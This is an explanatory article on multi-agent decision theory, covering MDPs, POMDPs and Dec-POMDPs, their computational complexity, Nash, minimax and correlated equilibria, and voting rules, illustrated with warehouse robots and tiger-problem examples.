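# Game theory, social choice and sequential planning for decisions among multiple AI agents

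## Basic ideas: deciding alone, in games and in groups

Multi-agent decision-making is the study of how several agents choose actions in a world they share. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a program, a robot, a large language model with tools, or a person. The subject draws on three older bodies of theory. Sequential planning, which came out of operations research, deals with a decision-maker who acts step by step without knowing for certain what each step will lead to. Game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a mathematical foundation in 1944, studies situations in which one agent's best choice depends on what others choose. Social choice theory, which goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, studies how a group can turn its members' separate preferences into one decision.

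All three are useful in a warehouse. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes floors where mobile robots carry shelves to workstations or packages to the right chute. The company runs hundreds of thousands of these robots. Each floor is a network of marked locations. A robot has a position, a heading, a goal and sometimes a load, and it can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. A central coordinator assigns the tasks. Even with a single owner, the robots get in each other's way, which according to the paper leads to problems such as congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves.

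If one firm owns a handful of delivery robots, it has a planning problem. It must decide which aisle each robot should take when aisles jam unpredictably and sensors err. If several firms rent space on the same floor and bring their own robots, each firm wants its own parcels out first. The short aisle saves time only if the other robots stay out of it, so no firm can work out its best route without guessing its neighbours' routes. Eventually the firms will also want a common rule about who gives way at a crossing. They will disagree about what the rule should be, so they will need a procedure for choosing one.

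### Planning when the agent sees the state

The standard model of one agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts:

- a set $S$ of states of the world;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
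- a reward $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Whoever defines the states must therefore include everything that affects what happens next. For example, if a robot slows as its battery drains, the state must include the battery's charge.

The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process stops after any given step, which gives the same expected sum. A policy is a rule for choosing actions after each history of observations. In an MDP with discounting, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

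To find it, write $V^*(s)$ for the most that an agent can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, when the agent takes the action that makes this total largest. The best policy chooses such an action in each state.

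As a made-up example of the equation, suppose a robot stands at the mouth of a short aisle. Reaching the station earns a reward of 10, each step carries a penalty of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Each attempt at the aisle takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot stays where it is. A detour always takes two steps, so its value is $-1 + 0.9(-1 + 0.9 \times 10) = 6.2$. The value $V$ of persisting with the aisle satisfies $V = -1 + 0.9(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2V)$, which gives about 7.6. The robot should therefore take the aisle and keep trying if it fails. The detour is better only if the chance of getting through is below about 47%.

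With thousands of states, solving such equations takes a computer. One method, value iteration, can start from a guess of zero for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeat with the improved numbers. Once two successive rounds differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every state, the policy read off from the numbers falls short of the optimum by less than $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.18.

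### Planning when it does not

All this supposes that the robot knows which state it is in. Real sensors make mistakes, and two stretches of shelving can look alike. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent no longer has the state to go on, so it keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every state, and revises it after each action and observation by Bayes' rule:

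$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with two closed doors, a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. A robot faces a similar problem when one of two aisles is blocked. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening points to the correct side 85% of the time. Both states are equally likely at first. The agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Multiplying each state's prior probability by the probability of hearing this gives $0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.425$ for left and $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$ for right, so the belief in "left" becomes $0.425/0.5 = 0.85$. The agent listens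 a second time and hears the tiger on the left again. The products are now $0.85 \times 0.85 = 0.7225$ and $0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.0225$, so the belief in "left" rises to $0.7225/0.745$, or about 0.97.

Whether a belief of 0.97 is enough to open a door depends on the payoffs. Opening the correct door gives 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and each listen gives −1. At a belief of 0.85, opening the other door has an expected payoff of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so it is better to listen again. At 0.97, the expected payoff is about +6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five.

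The model treats listening like any other action, so the agent listens when the expected improvement in its later choices outweighs the penalty for the time spent. The same calculation accounts for the penalty for opening the wrong door. The agent's belief, meaning its current probabilities for the hidden states, replaces its whole past, because remembering older observations would not help it choose better. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the planner now has to solve a continuous problem instead of a small one with hidden states. In a team that shares one reward but whose members each have their own sensors, a model known as the Dec-POMDP, each agent is also unsure what the others have observed. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) point out in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that such a team generally has no common belief to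 plan from.

### Games

A robot can treat a spill in the aisle as a hazard with a certain probability, but it cannot treat a competitor's robot that way if the competitor is choosing its own aisle with the first robot in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates this with a rock and a person at the top of a hill. Kicking the rock down requires only some physics, but the person will see the kick coming and respond.

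Game theorists describe each agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. For an agent that prefers *a* to *b* to *c*, the ordinal utilities 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. When chance is involved and we have to average utilities, the sizes of the gaps between them also matter, so the utility must be cardinal. The rewards in an MDP are cardinal.

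The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in a robbery but can prove only that they stole the getaway car. If one confesses and the other does not, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five years; if neither does, each serves two. Give freedom a utility of 4, two years 3, five years 2 and ten years 0. A payoff table sets out every combination of choices, with the first player's utility first:

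| | II confesses | II stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **I confesses** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **I stays silent** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If player II confesses, player I gets 2 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. If player II stays silent, player I gets 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. Confessing is better in both cases (it "strictly dominates" silence), and the same holds for player II. Both therefore confess and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by staying silent. Two firms that share the short aisle can face the same problem. Each gains by sending in one more robot whatever the other does, but when both do so, they cause a jam that neither wanted.

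Both players still confess when they move in turn instead of at the same moment, as a game tree shows. The tree sets out the moves in order, with a branch for every choice and the payoffs at the tips, and one solves it by working backwards from the tips. Suppose player I moves first and player II sees the move. If player I has stayed silent, player II gets 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent, and so confesses. If player I has confessed, player II gets 2 by confessing and 0 by staying silent, and so confesses again. Player I foresees both replies, expects 0 from silence and 2 from confessing, and confesses. An earlier promise to stay silent changes nothing, because nothing enforces it. This backward reasoning works for any finite game in which every player sees all earlier moves. If a player cannot see some of them, the tree can still represent the game, with a loop drawn around the points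 that the player cannot tell apart.

Mutual confession is an example of a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. (A strategy is game theory's word for a policy.) If $u_i$ is agent $i$'s utility, $s_i^*$ its strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ the strategies of all the others, the condition is

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } s_i.$$

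*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions. It proves that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may randomise. An equilibrium may be bad for the players, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and it may not be the only one. In one of Nash's examples, two players each get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. Two robots meeting head-on in an aisle face a similar problem, since they collide unless both keep left or both keep right. Each of those two outcomes is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each robot chooses by tossing a fair coin and has an expected payoff of −4.5. The definition of equilibrium gives no way to choose among the three, which is one reason to follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's advice to treat equilibria as tools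 for analysis before treating them as forecasts.

### Group decisions

For a group like the tenants who need one traffic rule, social choice usually starts with each voter's preference ranking. This is an ordering in which the voter can compare any two options, and anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. A profile contains one ranking for each voter. A voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a winner, or several in a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry calls this a social choice rule, and uses "aggregation rule" only for one that returns a whole collective ranking.

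The choice of function can change the winner. Suppose a hundred tenant firms vote on three proposals for which robot goes first at crossings: the one with the oldest order (*x*), the one carrying a load (*y*), or the one with the longest queue behind it (*z*). In a profile from the encyclopedia's discussion, 34 voters rank *x* over *y* over *z*, 33 rank *y* over *z* over *x*, and 33 rank *z* over *y* over *x*. Plurality rule, which counts only first places, picks *x*, even though 66 firms put it last. Proposal *y* beats *x* by 66 to 34 and *z* by 67 to 33, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that wins every head-to-head majority vote. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. The Borda rule, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, also picks *y*, with 133 points against 99 for *z* and 68 for *x*.

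The ballots in this election don't record how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. The profile would be the same whether the 34 firms at the top of the list gained a few seconds a day from *x* and the rest lost an hour, or the 34 gained an hour and the rest lost a few seconds. In the framework that the economist Kenneth Arrow introduced in 1951, statements that one person's preference is stronger than another's have no meaning.

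### What each framework takes for granted

The three frameworks start from different information about what the agents want. A planner with a team of robots has one reward function, shared by all the robots, though each robot may have observed different things. In the basic models of game theory, each agent has its own utility function and everyone knows the payoff table. The equilibrium condition compares each player's payoffs only with that same player's other payoffs, so nobody has to decide whether player I's 3 is worth as much as player II's 3. Someone running a vote usually has less information than either, only a set of reported rankings that may be false, with no agreed scale on which to add them up. Welfare, in the sense of the sum of everyone's utilities, therefore requires the extra assumption of a common unit, which is worth checking whenever a result depends on it.

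Money can sometimes serve as the unit for adding up agents' welfare. In *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026), self-interested agents that need routes through a shared space each report a cost per step. The system picks the set of routes with the highest total welfare according to those reports, and charges payments designed to make truthful reporting each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) also assumes that agents may misreport their costs and values. Both papers combine a planning problem, a game and a collective goal. A pure team planner would treat all reported costs as true, which is harmless when the agents share one owner but gives owners a reason to exaggerate when there are several.

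The evidence about such systems also comes in different forms, and none can replace the others. A theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold, but whether they do is an empirical question. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, for example, if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. If that chance is worse than even, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. A simulation can reach cases too complex for proof, but only those that somebody programmed. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) therefore limits its safety result to the scenarios tested, and *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) lists what its simulator left out, including blocked sensors, network delay and differences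 between robots. Experiments with people can reveal what a score misses. In a 2021 study of the cooperative card game Hanabi by Siu and colleagues, quoted in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, people clearly preferred a rule-based partner to a learning-based one, although the game scores did not differ significantly. A trial in a real building can show that a method works with actual floors and cameras, at least in that building. In *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse*, Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) steered four robots through six aisles using 30 fixed cameras. Operating records cover far more activity than such a trial. Amazon Robotics tested the *DeepFleet* models on seven days of data from seven floors, and the best of them came within 3.4% of the true share of time that robots lost to congestion.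 But those records come from floors running under the traffic rules then in force, so a good forecast of that traffic is not yet evidence of how the same robots would move under different rules.

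## Theory: planning for a team with one shared goal

Planning for a team of warehouse robots is harder than planning for a single robot, even when one firm owns them all. Each robot sees only what its own sensors detect, and it often has to act before it can learn what the others have found. The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It also covers card games such as Hanabi, in which players cannot see their own cards.

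### The model

A Dec-POMDP is a tuple $\langle n, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, h, b^0 \rangle$. The symbols $S$, $T$, $R$ and $O$ mean the same as in a POMDP, with these changes for a team of $n$ agents:

- each agent $i$ has its own set $A_i$ of actions, and $T$, $R$ and $O$ depend on the joint action $a$, which consists of one action per agent;
- the whole team shares the one reward $R(s,a)$;
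- each agent has its own set $\Omega_i$ of observations, and sees only its own part $o_i$ of the joint observation $o$.

The tuple also fixes the horizon $h$, which is the number of steps, and the probability $b^0(s)$ of starting in each state.

With one agent, this is a POMDP. With a separate reward for each agent, it becomes a game.

Agent $i$'s policy assigns an action to every history of its own observations, and a joint policy contains one such policy per agent. In the usual arrangement, which Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008) describe in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, a planner who knows the whole model computes all the policies in advance and gives them to the agents. The agents then follow them, communicating only in ways the model includes. The policies can be deterministic, because some deterministic joint policy is always optimal. The agents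 do not observe the rewards, because a reward could reveal part of the hidden state.

The agents cannot plan from a single team belief, as one agent would in a POMDP, because updating that belief by Bayes' rule requires the joint action and the joint observation, and no agent has either. A robot could try to guess what its partner has seen, but the partner's behaviour depends on its own guesses about the first robot, and so on without end.

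### Two agents and a tiger

The two-agent version of the tiger problem illustrates this drawback. Each agent has the same choices as in the single-agent version, and when both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, independently of the other. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and both agents hear only noise in that step. Neither agent can tell that this has happened.

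*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2013) computes the team's highest expected reward as −4.00 over two steps, 5.19 over three and 4.80 over four.

Over two steps, the agents should listen twice. If each opened a door after one listen, they would choose different doors 25.5% of the time, and the expected reward for the second step would be −12.2, compared with −2 for listening again. Over three steps, they should listen twice, and then each should open a door only if it has heard the tiger on the same side both times. The table gives the chance of each outcome in the third step and the standard rewards, which Karabulut and Braun (2026) list in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*.

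| Outcome of the third step | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | 20 | 0.522 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | 9 | 0.368 |
| Both listen | −2 | 0.065 |
| They open different doors | −100 | 0.033 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 | 0.011 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 | 0.001 |

The average reward of this step is 9.19. Subtracting 4 for the two rounds of listening leaves 5.19. Over four steps, the best plan is to listen three times and open only if all three sounds agree. The third round of listening raises the expected reward of the last step by 1.61, to 10.80, but has a penalty of 2. The team ends up slightly worse off than over three steps because it must act at every step in this model.

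A planner could find these policies by trying them all, but not for long. With two possible sounds, an agent can meet $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ different histories in three steps, counting the empty one at the start, and it needs one of three actions for each. That makes $3^7 = 2{,}187$ policies per agent, or about 4.8 million pairs. At four steps there are 15 histories, so each agent has $3^{15}$ policies, about 14 million, and there are about $2 \times 10^{14}$ pairs. At six steps the number of pairs is about $10^{60}$. In general an agent has

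$$|A_i|^{(|\Omega_i|^h - 1)/(|\Omega_i| - 1)}$$

policies, which is doubly exponential in the horizon: the exponent itself grows exponentially.

### How hard the problem is

Trying every policy is a crude method, so the time it takes does not prove that the problem is hard. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proves that, with two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, it is NEXP-complete to decide whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least some target amount.

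NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the length of the problem's description. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, because every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so Dec-POMDPs, which are NEXP-complete, have none either, even if P equals NP. Solving them exactly probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. By comparison, a finite-horizon MDP takes polynomial time, and the exact algorithms for a finite-horizon POMDP take exponential time. A planner therefore probably cannot convert a Dec-POMDP efficiently into a POMDP and solve it with established methods.

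The proof resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. It starts from a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The goal is to cover an $n \times n$ grid with tiles of a few types, following rules about which types may be adjacent and which type goes in the top left corner. The puzzle's description is short because $n$ takes few digits to write, but the grid can be enormous.

In the matching Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses 1 if the agents name different tiles for the same square, put the wrong tile in the corner, or name tiles for neighbouring squares that do not fit together. Otherwise it gets 0. Neither agent knows the other's square, so to guarantee 0, each needs a tile chosen for every square in the grid, and both agents' choices must come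 from the same valid tiling. The team can therefore expect 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If the agents could compare squares first, they could pick two tiles that fit and get 0 even if the rest of the grid could not be tiled.

If the process never ends, no algorithm can find the exact optimum in every case. With discounted rewards, Bernstein and colleagues' policy iteration method can get as close to the optimum as the planner likes. It represents each agent's policy as a machine with a finite number of memory states. The machines can also share a source of random numbers, which lets agents coordinate their choices without telling each other what they have seen.

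### What makes it easier

Letting the agents talk is the most direct remedy. Suppose both tiger agents could announce what they heard, free and at once. After one listen they would agree 74.5% of the time, and their shared belief would then be 0.97, as if one agent had heard the same side twice. They could open the other door together when they agreed and listen again when they did not. Working through the rewards in the table gives the following values for different kinds of sharing:

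| | No sharing | Sharing one step late | Sharing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | −4.0 | −4.0 | 10.8 |
| Three steps | 5.2 | 8.8 | 13.0 |

Over two steps, instant messages are worth 14.8 to the team and late ones nothing, because they arrive after the last decision. Oliehoek and colleagues proved in 2008 that a longer delay can never raise the best achievable value.

Free communication also changes the kind of problem the planner has to solve. With instant sharing, the tiger team has a common belief and faces an ordinary POMDP, or an MDP if the pooled observations fully reveal the state. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, point out that when messages reduce the team's reward, the penalty may be so high that sending one is never worthwhile, so the worst case stays as hard as without communication. They also show that if the pooled observations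 reveal the state and all messages carry the same penalty, no language does better than sending one's latest observation. Agents can also signal without messages. For example, two robots might agree beforehand to meet at one place if one sees the other at a certain spot, and at another place otherwise.

A Dec-POMDP whose pooled observations always reveal the state is called a Dec-MDP. This property helps little when agents cannot pool their observations, and Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that Dec-MDPs with three or more agents are still NEXP-complete. Their proof turns any two-agent Dec-POMDP into a Dec-MDP by adding a third agent that observes the full state but whose actions have no effect.

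Planning becomes easier when, in addition to the Dec-MDP property, each robot's movements and sensor readings depend only on its own position and actions, so that robots affect one another only through the shared reward. Goldman and Zilberstein show that each robot then knows its own local state and can choose actions without remembering how it got there. A robot with 50 possible positions and 20 steps to plan needs a table of 1,000 entries, instead of an action for each of more than $10^{32}$ histories. The problem becomes NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed plan in polynomial time, although finding the best one may still take exponential time. They left open whether independence lowers the complexity when the pooled observations do not reveal the state. If the robots only have to reach one fixed meeting point, and every move carries the same penalty, each can plan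 its own shortest route and the whole problem takes polynomial time. Robots that squeeze past each other in narrow aisles are not independent, so these results apply to a warehouse only where the robots' routes stay apart.

### Two ways to plan exactly

Dynamic programming builds each agent's policy backwards from the last step. A policy is a tree with an action at the root, a branch for each observation, and a smaller tree for the remaining steps at the end of each branch. With one step left, a tiger agent has three trees: listen, open left and open right. For two steps, the planner combines each root action with every way of assigning a one-step tree to each of the two sounds, which gives $3 \times 3^2 = 27$ trees. Three steps would give $3 \times 27^2 = 2{,}187$, the number counted earlier.

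To slow this growth, the planner prunes trees after every round. A tree's value depends on the state and on which trees the other agents are following. The planner uses a linear program to test whether, for every probability distribution over these, some other tree does at least as well. If so, it removes the tree. Removing one agent's trees leaves the other agents fewer possibilities to consider, which may make some of their trees useless too, so the planner repeats the test for each agent until it can remove no more. After the last round, it evaluates the remaining combinations of trees from the starting probabilities and keeps the best.

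In the tiger problem, all three one-step trees survive because each is the best choice in some situation. At least 12 of the 27 two-step trees do not. In those 12, the agent opens a door and then chooses its next action based on what it hears, which is random at that point. Each is therefore equivalent to a coin toss between two simpler trees that ignore the sound, one of which must be at least as good. Removing the 12 leaves 15 trees, so the next round produces $3 \times 15^2 = 675$ trees instead of 2,187.

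Planning forwards makes use of something that no single observation reveals, namely the plan itself. The planner cannot know what the agents will observe. But for any plan for the first few steps, it can calculate the probability of each combination of a state $s$ and a joint observation history $\theta$. If the plan prescribes joint action $a$ after history $\theta$, then

$$P(s', \theta o) = \sum_s P(s,\theta)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o),$$

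where $\theta o$ is the history $\theta$ followed by the new observation $o$. This distribution is called an occupancy state. At each step, the planner chooses a decision rule for every agent, which is a table from that agent's possible histories to its actions. The current occupancy state and the chosen rules determine both the expected reward and the next occupancy state. The planner therefore faces an MDP with nothing hidden, and the Bellman equation applies again. The probabilities in the first tiger table come from this kind of calculation: take the occupancy state after two listens and apply the rule "open if both sounds agree".

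The common-information approach extends this to teams that share some of what they know while they act, such as all observations more than two steps old. It introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only the shared information and sends each agent a rule for acting on its private observations. Every agent also has the shared information, so each can work out the same rules for itself, and the team needs no actual coordinator. The agents then have a common belief to plan from, though it covers their private observations as well as the state of the world.

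The complexity theorem still holds with either idea. By the fourth step of the tiger problem, each agent has eight possible histories and therefore $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible decision rules, so there are 43 million pairs to consider for a single occupancy state. It helps if agents regularly share their observations, because only the recent ones stay private. With a one-step delay, the number of rules to compare at each decision does not grow with the horizon.

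### Does the worst case matter?

Hardness proofs concern worst cases, such as problems constructed to encode tiling puzzles, and practical problems such as planning in a warehouse may be easier. Oliehoek and colleagues made this objection in 2013 and supported it with results. Their program extends a plan forwards and drops any partial plan whose most optimistic estimate is below what a complete plan already achieves. It also merges histories that leave an agent with the same beliefs about the state and about its partners' histories. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that has heard left and then right knows as much as one that has heard right and then left.

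On an ordinary desktop processor, the search took 46 seconds for the six-step tiger problem, which has $10^{60}$ joint policies. It took 11 seconds for a 900-step problem in which two stations share a radio channel and must avoid transmitting at the same time. These times exclude calculating the optimistic estimates, which took hours in some difficult cases. The program ran out of time on the seven-step tiger problem, and on a problem in which two robots push boxes, it could not plan beyond four steps. The radio problem was easy because all of an agent's histories merged into one, which the researchers discovered only by solving the problem.

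Even finding a joint policy within a fixed distance of the optimum is NEXP-complete, according to a proof by Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein that the paper cites. Some fast methods keep only a few trees per agent in each round of dynamic programming. Others improve one agent's policy at a time while holding the rest fixed, and stop at a Nash equilibrium that may be far from the team's best. These methods can handle long horizons or large teams, but nobody can say in general how much reward they miss. The objection is right that many particular problems are tractable, but the theorem rules out any guarantee that a new problem will be.

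### Larger teams and language models

Much of the recent work on exact planning exploits symmetry. If 12 identical robots each choose between two actions, there are 495 ways for eight of them to choose the first, but often only how many choose it matters. Earlier work that counted actions and observations made the model smaller but the set of policies larger. Karabulut and Braun instead count how many agents follow each policy. They prove that the running time of exact dynamic programming grows only polynomially with team size when the horizon and the number of groups of interchangeable agents are fixed.

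In a two-step problem with the tiger's actions and sounds, the method reduces the number of combinations for two agents from 729 to 378, which hardly justifies the extra bookkeeping. For twelve agents, it reduces the number from $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ to about 2.7 billion. But the polynomial's degree depends on the number of policies per agent, which rises from 27 at two steps to 2,187 at three, so the horizon remains the obstacle.

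Other researchers model teams of language models as Dec-POMDPs. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), an observation is typically a prompt, and each model acts on as much of its own history as fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (2025) treats a message as an action by its sender and as part of each recipient's observation. Exact methods are infeasible here because a model's possible actions include any text it might write, so there are too many policy trees to list.

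Some recent systems train agents' policies instead of enumerating them. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) uses a central trainer that learns from the whole team's records, much as the classical planner works out every agent's policy in advance. The paper identifies two main difficulties, which are that feedback is rare or late and that a shared reward does not show which agent earned it. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) updates every agent using the same score, calculated from the team's total reward. This avoids the need for a central model to evaluate the team's situation, which the paper considers resource-intensive and unstable for language models.

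All these methods let the team prepare together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studies models that have to cooperate without agreeing on anything beforehand. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro could remove a wall for a guaranteed reward of 5, or try for 10 by using a light to tell its partner "cat" or "dog". It reasoned that "on" would usually mean "cat", but noted that nothing made this reading better than the opposite. A planner would pick either code and give it to both agents. Agents who have never met can't use the Dec-POMDP to choose a code, because both codes are equally good solutions to it.

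## Theory: equilibria among agents with different goals

Two robots with the same owner may fail to coordinate, but they have the same goal. If they belong to rival firms, a planner has no single reward to maximise. Game theory instead studies which combinations of strategies would last when every agent pursues its own interests, and whether the agents could find them.

### Exactly opposed interests

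The oldest general result covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose a robot can take a fast north aisle or a slow south aisle, and a competitor can block one of them. The robot's firm earns 4 if the robot gets through the north aisle, 2 if it gets through the south aisle, and nothing if it is blocked. The competitor loses whatever the firm earns.

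If the robot always takes the same aisle, the competitor can block it and leave the firm with nothing. If the robot goes north with probability 1/3, the firm's expected payoff is 4/3 whichever aisle the competitor blocks. The competitor can hold the firm to that amount by blocking the north aisle two-thirds of the time. The robot takes the north aisle less often, even though it is worth more, because the competitor is more likely to block it.

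John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in this way. Let $A_{ij}$ be the first player's payoff when the players choose actions $i$ and $j$, and let $x$ and $y$ be their mixed strategies, meaning probabilities over their actions. Then

$$\max_x \min_y x^\top A y = \min_y \max_x x^\top A y.$$

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. This minimax theorem assumes finitely many actions, exactly opposed payoffs, and random choices that the opponent cannot predict. The guarantee holds even against an irrational opponent, whose mistakes can only help the other player. Choosing among equilibria is also not a problem, because any optimal strategy for one player is in equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other.

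### Nash's theorem and its price

Nash's existence theorem keeps the finite sets of actions and the random choices, but allows any number of players and any payoffs. His 1951 proof imagines every player adjusting its mixed strategy at once. Let $g_i(a)$ be the amount that player $i$ would gain by switching to action $a$ while the others stay put, or zero if it would gain nothing. The player then moves probability towards the actions that would have done better:

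$$x_i'(a) = \frac{x_i(a) + g_i(a)}{1 + \sum_b g_i(b)}.$$

This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. In such a set, each player uses some action that earns no more than the player's average payoff, so $g_i$ is zero for that action. The adjustment would lower that action's probability if any other action offered a gain. The probability is unchanged, so no action offers a gain, and the strategies form an equilibrium.

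The proof gives no method for finding the fixed point. An equilibrium strategy also does not protect a player as a minimax strategy does, because it is a best response only if the others play their equilibrium strategies.

### Almost the same goal, and a bad equilibrium

Agents whose goals nearly agree can still have very bad equilibria. An example is the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994. An airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller, separately, to claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each traveller that amount. Otherwise, it pays the lower claim plus 2 to the traveller who made it, and the lower claim minus 2 to the other.

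If both players claim 100, each gets 100. But against a claim of 100, a claim of 99 pays 101. Against 99, the best claim is 98, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. To see why, suppose that the highest claim either player ever makes in equilibrium is some $M$ above 2. The player who makes it could lower it to $M-1$ without losing anything, and would gain if the other player had claimed $M$ or $M-1$. So the other player must always claim less than $M-1$. Lowering the claim further rules out $M-2$, $M-3$ and so on down to 2 in the same way, which leaves the other player no possible claim.

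Now suppose that people want the lower of the two claims to be as high as possible. Each agent's utility is always within 2 points of the lower claim, which can be as high as 100, but in equilibrium the lower claim is only 2. The agents agree with people about every large difference between outcomes but disagree about differences of a point or two, and these small differences lead them to undercut each other at each step.

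*Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* (Conitzer, 2024) uses a game of this kind to show that aligning each agent separately is not enough, because the result also depends on how small errors in the agents' utility functions interact. In the game, two agents each pick a number. Each agent's utility function agrees almost exactly with humanity's, but the only equilibrium is terrible for the agents and for people. Setting the bonus and penalty to zero would remove the incentive to undercut, so changing the rules can help even when improving the agents would not.

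### Correlated equilibrium

A shared signal can also help. Here is a game between two robots from different firms that meet at a crossing:

| | II yields | II presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **I yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **I presses on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one robot presses on and the other yields, for a total payoff of 9. In a third, each robot yields with probability 2/3, and the expected total is about 9.3.

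Suppose a traffic controller tells both robots to yield half the time. The rest of the time, it picks one robot at random to press on and tells the other to yield. Each robot hears only its own instruction. If a robot is told to press on, the other will yield, so obeying earns it 7 instead of 6. If it is told to yield, the other will also yield with probability 2/3, so its expected payoff is 4.67 whether it obeys or not. Neither robot gains by disobeying, so the controller doesn't need the power to punish them, and the expected total payoff rises to 10.5.

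Robert Aumann introduced this idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. It is a probability distribution $p$ over joint actions that satisfies, for every agent $i$, every action $a_i$ it might hear and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

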